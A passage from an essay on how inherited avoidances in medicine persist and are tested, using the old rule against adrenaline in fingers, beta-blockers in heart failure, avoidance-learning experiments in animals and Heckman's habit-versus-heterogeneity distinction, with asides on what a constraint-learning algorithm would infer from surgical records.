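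Researchers would need outcomes to sort those out, and the worst outcome, bile duct injury, is too rare to be much use. If it happened in one operation in 300, there would be a 72% chance of no injury in 99 operations. Researchers would also have to count smaller mistakes. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for deciding what these are, which surgeons recently agreed on behalf of the main European and American societies for keyhole surgery. It defines an error as a preventable, unintentional mistake during surgery, whether or not it has consequences. This definition is helpful for studying avoidance because it includes near misses.

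In this framework, researchers first use video to break the operation into steps. They then interview experts, typically more than 15, about each step, including errors the experts have made or seen. The experts rate every step and variation as mandatory, optional or prohibited over several rounds, with 70% agreement as the suggested threshold. A larger group, nearly 200 in one earlier project, scores each error for its importance and its impact on patients. Those scores determine which errors go into the final assessment. In that assessment, trained raters watch videos and grade each area of competence from one to four.

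"Prohibited" is a welcome addition because experts must now consider whether each item is something not to do. The checklists in the omission studies listed almost only things to do. The societies plan to try the method on hernia repair first. The American society has already developed an assessment for gallbladder removal through its own, similar process.

Like those checklists, though, the list of errors comes from interviews, so it can't include a movement that experts avoid without knowing it. An algorithm that identified such a movement would appear to be wrong. To check whether it was right, researchers would also have to record outcomes such as bleeding, bile leaks and repeat operations, which occur whether or not an expert has thought of the cause.

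## Adrenaline in finger surgery: an avoidance with no harm behind it

Researchers who check outcomes sometimes find that an avoidance prevents no harm. For much of the twentieth century, medical schools taught future surgeons never to inject adrenaline (epinephrine) into a finger. Adrenaline narrows blood vessels, and teachers feared that a finger without enough blood would die. Lalonde (2017), in *Conceptual origins, current practice, and views of wide awake hand surgery*, quotes the rhyme that students learned: "Never inject epinephrine into fingers, nose, penis and toes".

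Surgeons had good reasons to want to use adrenaline in fingers. It narrows the blood vessels, which reduces bleeding and helps the surgeon see. Without it, surgeons usually control the bleeding with a tourniquet on the arm, which is painful, so many patients also need sedation. With adrenaline and a local anaesthetic, the patient can stay awake and bend the finger while the surgeon checks a repaired tendon.

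### Where the belief came from

The belief started with reports of fingers that died after a local anaesthetic. In 2001 the surgeon Keith Denkler searched 120 years of medical literature and found 48 such cases. Fitzcharles-Bowe, Denkler and Lalonde (2006), in *Finger Injection with High-Dose (1:1,000) Epinephrine*, point out that only 21 of these cases involved adrenaline, and the reports gave its concentration in only four. None involved adrenaline mixed with lidocaine, an anaesthetic available since 1948.

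Before then, surgeons mostly used procaine, which is a more likely cause of the injuries. According to *Myth or Modality*, a survey of surgeons in Pakistan, procaine had a pH of 3.6, which could fall to about 1 after long or warm storage, making it roughly 400 times as acidic. Bottles had no expiry dates until 1972, so a surgeon could easily inject old stock. Hot water was another cause. Denkler counted 14 cases in which a patient put a numb finger in very hot water to get the feeling back and burned it without noticing.

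Lalonde also argues that more fingers died after procaine alone (27) than after procaine with adrenaline (21). But nobody knows how often surgeons used each, so the old reports can't show whether adrenaline raised the risk. If half of all injections contained adrenaline, these counts would suggest that it made no difference or helped slightly. If only a quarter did, the same counts would mean that adrenaline more than doubled the risk.

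They were still enough to establish the rule. Lalonde thinks Bunnell's 1944 textbook of hand surgery cemented it, four years before lidocaine and 13 years before phentolamine, a drug that reverses the effect of adrenaline. *Digital anesthesia with epinephrine* (2004) reports that major textbooks were still reinforcing it sixty years later.

### 3,110 injections

Not every surgeon avoided adrenaline in fingers. As a medical student in 1975, Lalonde watched a hand surgeon at Queen's University in Canada routinely inject it, and he says most hand surgeons in Ottawa did the same. He later helped run the Dalhousie project, which tested whether the practice was safe.

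The team first checked that phentolamine worked. Eighteen hand surgeons, including Lalonde, had adrenaline injected into two of their own fingers and phentolamine into one of the two. In the pair of hands that Lalonde shows in a photograph, the finger given phentolamine was pink again within an hour, while the other took five hours.

From 2002 to 2004, nine surgeons in six cities recorded every planned operation in which they injected low-dose adrenaline (at most 1 part in 100,000) into a hand or finger. In 3,110 cases, no patient lost any tissue or needed phentolamine.

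Recording consecutive cases matters because it stops surgeons from leaving out the ones that went badly. But 3,110 cases without tissue death don't prove the risk is zero. If one injection in 1,000 caused tissue death, the chance of seeing none in 3,110 would still be about 4%. So the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000, though the upper limit for fingers alone is higher because some of the injections went into the hand.

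The project had no comparison group, but a smaller study summarized in NEJM (2011) did. The researchers looked back at 611 patients who had received lidocaine with adrenaline and 500 who had received lidocaine alone. None of the 611 developed gangrene, and they were no more likely than the 500 to have nerve injuries or slow healing.

The most recent review, *Risk-Stratified Use of Topical and Infiltrative Local Anesthetics in High-Risk Dermatologic Surgery*, reaches the same conclusion. It cites a 2015 review by Ilicki, who combined 23 studies covering 2,797 injections and found no case of adrenaline permanently cutting off a finger's blood supply. It also cites more than 200,000 operations on toes and the front of the foot.

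People sometimes accidentally inject a finger with adrenaline 100 times as concentrated as the surgical mixture, which is a harsher test than surgery. Fitzcharles-Bowe and colleagues collected 59 such cases, 32 of which received no treatment, and none of the fingers lost tissue.

Lalonde discusses five recent reports of finger death after lidocaine with adrenaline and finds none of them convincing, partly because two look like burns. He is the best-known advocate of the technique, so a reader less committed to it might well attribute one or two of the cases to adrenaline. Even then, the danger would be far smaller than the rhyme implied.

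### What a learner would have made of the records

Suppose someone had given an inverse constraint learner the records of 1,000 finger operations from a hospital that followed the rule. The known reward would have favoured adrenaline, because it reduces bleeding and makes the tourniquet unnecessary. The surgeons could also have used it. Lalonde says all Canadian plastic surgeons used adrenaline in ears and noses, despite the rhyme's warning about noses, so they had the drug and knew how to inject it.

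Even if an unconstrained surgeon would have chosen adrenaline in only 1% of finger operations, the chance of 1,000 operations without it is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so the learner would have concluded that a constraint forbade adrenaline in fingers.

It would have been right that the surgeons followed such a rule. But anyone who took the constraint as evidence of a harm would have been wrong, and couldn't have discovered the mistake from the outcomes in those records, because no finger had received adrenaline.

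Interviews wouldn't have helped much. A surgeon asked about adrenaline would have said that it kills fingers, which matches the record of surgeons avoiding it. But the answer and the avoidance both came from the same textbook, so their agreement adds almost no evidence that adrenaline is harmful.

Records from Ottawa would have helped, because Scobee and Sastry's original method would have dropped the constraint after the first injection. More tolerant methods, such as Anwar and colleagues', could have treated the Ottawa surgeons as experts who occasionally lapse and kept the constraint. Tolerance is usually an advantage, but here the exceptions were the only direct evidence of what adrenaline does to a finger. An analyst should find out what happened to the patients in such cases before dismissing the exceptions as lapses.

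This avoidance was never tacit, which limits the example. The textbooks named the drug, the part of the body and the injury, so Denkler knew which reports to look for and the Dalhousie team knew what to count. If surgeons had only felt uneasy about some way of holding a finger, nobody would have had a claim to test. Tacit avoidances may therefore be mistaken more often than written ones, though nobody seems to have measured this.

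### Beta-blockers in heart failure

The adrenaline rule mostly cost patients comfort and convenience. A similar avoidance in heart failure cost lives.

In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood. Beta-blockers slow the heart and weaken its contractions, so doctors long believed that these drugs were dangerous for patients with heart failure. Two large trials published in 1999 showed the opposite. In CIBIS-II, researchers randomly assigned 2,647 patients to a beta-blocker called bisoprolol or to a placebo, in addition to their usual treatment. Over an average of 1.3 years, 17.3% of the placebo group died, compared with 11.8% of the bisoprolol group, or one death prevented for every 18 patients treated. In MERIT-HF, which had 3,991 patients in two nearly equal groups, 217 died on placebo and 145 on metoprolol, another beta-blocker.

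The danger was real, however. A full dose can make heart failure worse in the first days or weeks, and the benefit takes longer to appear. In CIBIS-II, patients started on 1.25 mg of bisoprolol a day and worked up to as much as 10 mg. A doctor who had once tried an ordinary dose and watched the patient deteriorate would have had reason not to try again.

A learner trained on earlier records would have found a constraint against beta-blockers in heart failure. The constraint was partly sound, since it ruled out a high first dose. But the records contained almost no patients who had started on a low dose and continued for a year, so nobody could have used them to separate the sound part from the rest. The few patients who did get the drug were also probably unusual. This kind of confounding affects all hospital records, and randomization solved it here.

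### Why the dogs kept jumping

Avoidances like these can last because people who avoid something don't find out what would have happened otherwise. Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, describes an experiment on a simple version of this in dogs, which Solomon, Kamin and Wynne had published the year before. They gave the dogs a signal followed by a strong electric shock, which a dog could avoid by jumping over a barrier as soon as the signal came. Once the dogs had learned this, the researchers stopped the shocks but kept giving the signal. The dogs went on jumping through all 200 test trials, with no sign of slowing down.

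A dog that jumps in time gets no shock whether the apparatus is on or off, so it can't learn from the absence of a shock whether the danger remains. Only a dog that stays put can find out, and a single trial would be enough.

Surgeons have a harder problem. If a surgeon suspects that adrenaline kills one finger in 100, a single good result is very little evidence against it. It takes about 300 good results in a row to bring the chance of seeing them by luck below 5%, and the surgeon is responsible for any finger that dies along the way. Phentolamine, the antidote to adrenaline, made the experiment less risky. Lalonde decided to use adrenaline in every finger with good circulation until he needed the antidote, and after more than 2,000 cases he still had not needed it.

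Solomon and his colleagues measured bodily signs of fear in the dogs and found that, soon after training, these appeared only after a dog had jumped. Most of the dogs kept jumping long after the signs had disappeared. *Avoidance learning*, a review, treats this as strong evidence against the theory that fear drives each act of avoidance. The finding also complicates the idea of looking for avoidances when surgeons become more attentive. A surgeon may be calm near a real danger because they have avoided it so often that it no longer concerns them.

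The dogs had to act to stay safe, whereas the surgeons only had to refrain from using adrenaline. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, calls these active and passive avoidance and argues that they work in similar ways. In preliminary observations of passive avoidance, his laboratory swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When the puppies later had only horsemeat, they starved to death rather than eat it. Solomon thought that a rewarded alternative makes such training especially effective. The surgeons' alternative was the tourniquet, which worked well enough that few of them needed to question the rule.

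In some experiments, avoidance eventually fades. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that began to wait past the time of the old shock after about 270 trials without one. Long practice seems to slow this down. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats trained for either 8 or 20 days to escape a shock by moving to a platform. The researchers then blocked the platform for four days and played the warning tone without shocks, so the rats could learn that the tone was harmless. At the end, the rats with 20 days of training still froze more than those with 8, and they kept avoiding afterwards.

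The comparison with surgeons is imperfect, because the dogs had felt the shock, while nearly all surgeons had only heard that adrenaline kills fingers. A profession's avoidance is arguably more durable than a dog's, because surgeons teach it to students, who have even less reason to know whether the danger still exists.

### Habit or a lasting reason

A surgeon who avoided adrenaline last year will probably avoid it this year, but that pattern alone doesn't show that the avoidance is a habit. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations for why people who have done something before are more likely to do it again. Doing it may have changed their preferences, costs or options, which he calls true state dependence. Or they may already have differed from other people in some lasting way that the data don't include, so that past behaviour only appears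 to influence present behaviour.

Heckman illustrates this with urns of red and black balls. In a surgical version, each surgeon draws a ball from their own urn before an operation and uses adrenaline if it is red. If every urn has a different mixture that never changes, past draws help predict future ones, but only because they show which urn the surgeon has. If all the urns start the same and each red draw adds more red balls, past draws change the odds of future ones.

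Habit is easy to confuse with stable differences between surgeons. Suppose half of surgeons use adrenaline in 90% of operations and the other half in 10%, and no surgeon's choice depends on what they did last time. Across the whole group, surgeons who used it in their last operation use it in the next one 82% of the time, compared with 18% for those who did not. The gap looks like a strong habit, but it comes entirely from differences between surgeons. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to follow each surgeon over time and check whether that surgeon's rate changes after using the drug.

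In his own study of married women's employment, Heckman found both effects. Past work made women beyond childbearing age more likely to work later, but methods that didn't properly account for lasting differences between the women greatly exaggerated this effect.

Surgeons who have never used adrenaline don't become comfortable with it, so they keep avoiding it. This habit is a case of true state dependence. The avoidance could also come from a lasting difference between surgeons, where some have a current reason to avoid the drug, such as having many patients with poor circulation. A surgeon who has never used adrenaline provides no variation to study, however long the record is, so researchers need something to interrupt the avoidance before they can distinguish the two explanations.

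| What happens | If surgeons have a current reason | If they avoid the drug from habit |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon who usually avoids the drug has to use it | Goes back to avoiding it | Often uses it again |
| A newcomer arrives who never learned the rule | Begins to avoid it after some experience | Keeps using it, with no worse results |
| A new tool removes the suspected danger | Begins to use it after hearing of the change | Still avoids it |

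Some interruptions happen naturally. Lalonde mentions that operating without a tourniquet particularly helps patients with lymphedema, a swelling caused by poor fluid drainage. A surgeon who normally avoids adrenaline might use it for such a patient in place of a tourniquet. If the surgeon then began using it for other patients, the avoidance probably came from inexperience rather than anything about the patients.

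Comparing newcomers with veterans works only if the newcomers learned something different. In *Perceptions and practices of epinephrine use with local anesthetics in end-arterial areas*, a survey of Jordanian doctors, only about 40% of those who operate on fingers and toes agreed that adrenaline is safe there. According to the survey, practice during residency and fear of complications may explain this. If young surgeons learn to avoid the drug before they treat patients on their own, they will behave like their teachers, and the comparison will reveal nothing. It would be better to compare surgeons who trained in Ottawa in the 1970s with surgeons whose teachers enforced the rule against adrenaline, once both had moved to the same hospital.

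The adrenaline rule had a very clear test of the third kind. Lidocaine replaced procaine, the anaesthetic that had probably killed the fingers, and phentolamine later provided an antidote in case adrenaline was dangerous after all. Many surgeons still avoided adrenaline, which shows that their behaviour no longer tracked the danger. But they may have been avoiding it deliberately, because most of them presumably didn't know that procaine was the likely cause and still believed the warning.

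A rule can also give surgeons a current reason to keep a habit. *WALANT in hand surgery* (Rougereau, El Khoury and colleagues, 2022) reports that the French marketing authorization for adrenaline prohibits its use in fingers and toes. A French surgeon may know all the evidence and still avoid the drug for fear of being sued. Such a surgeon is avoiding a real harm, but not one to the patient. Watching what French surgeons do after they move to Canada, or if the authorization changed, would show how much of the avoidance depends on the rule.

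### When nobody remembers the reason

A good reply is that an inherited avoidance may contain knowledge that no living practitioner has. Earlier generations may have seen a rare disaster, stopped doing whatever caused it and passed on the rule without the explanation. Finding that today's experts act from habit would then show only why they follow the rule, not that it is useless. On this view, people should be reluctant to drop a practice just because nobody can justify it.

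The adrenaline case gives this reply some support, because the old rule did protect a few people. *WALANT–Epinephrine injection may lead to short term, reversible episodes* found, in 17 patients, that an injection could briefly lower the oxygen in a fingertip to critical levels, though it always recovered. The study excluded anyone with poor circulation. *Late-Onset Digital Ischaemia after WALANT* lists patients who should still not get adrenaline in a finger, including those with Raynaud's phenomenon, which makes the small vessels of the fingers spasm, and those with a reattached finger.

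It also describes a 74-year-old woman with none of these conditions. Four hours after her operation, her finger was cold, blue and completely numb. The hospital had no phentolamine, but another drug restored the blood flow within minutes and she recovered fully. Without treatment, she might have lost the finger.

So the rule had some basis but was far too broad, and the beta-blocker rule was too broad in a similar way. Before rejecting an unexplained avoidance, a researcher should consider whether a narrower version is correct, such as one that covers only certain patients or doses.

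To tell whether an avoidance reflects lost knowledge or an empty habit, researchers need outcomes from cases where people did the avoided thing. Those cases have to include the kinds of patients the rule might protect. The Dalhousie surgeons recorded planned operations, and Lalonde chose fingers with good circulation, so their results don't show that adrenaline is safe for everyone. Researchers also have to measure outcomes other than the feared injury. In *Complication rates in hand surgery*, Kenny and McInerney still see uncertainty about how the technique compares overall with other kinds of anaesthesia.

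The sample must also be large enough to reveal the harm in question. The Dalhousie cases were only just enough to make a risk of 1 in 1,000 implausible. Doing the same for a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases, which a hospital with 500 suitable operations a year would need sixty years to collect. For rare harms, the practical solution is to pool records from places with different customs, as Ottawa and the rest of Canada could have done in 1975, but when the avoidance is tacit, somebody would first have to notice that the customs differ.
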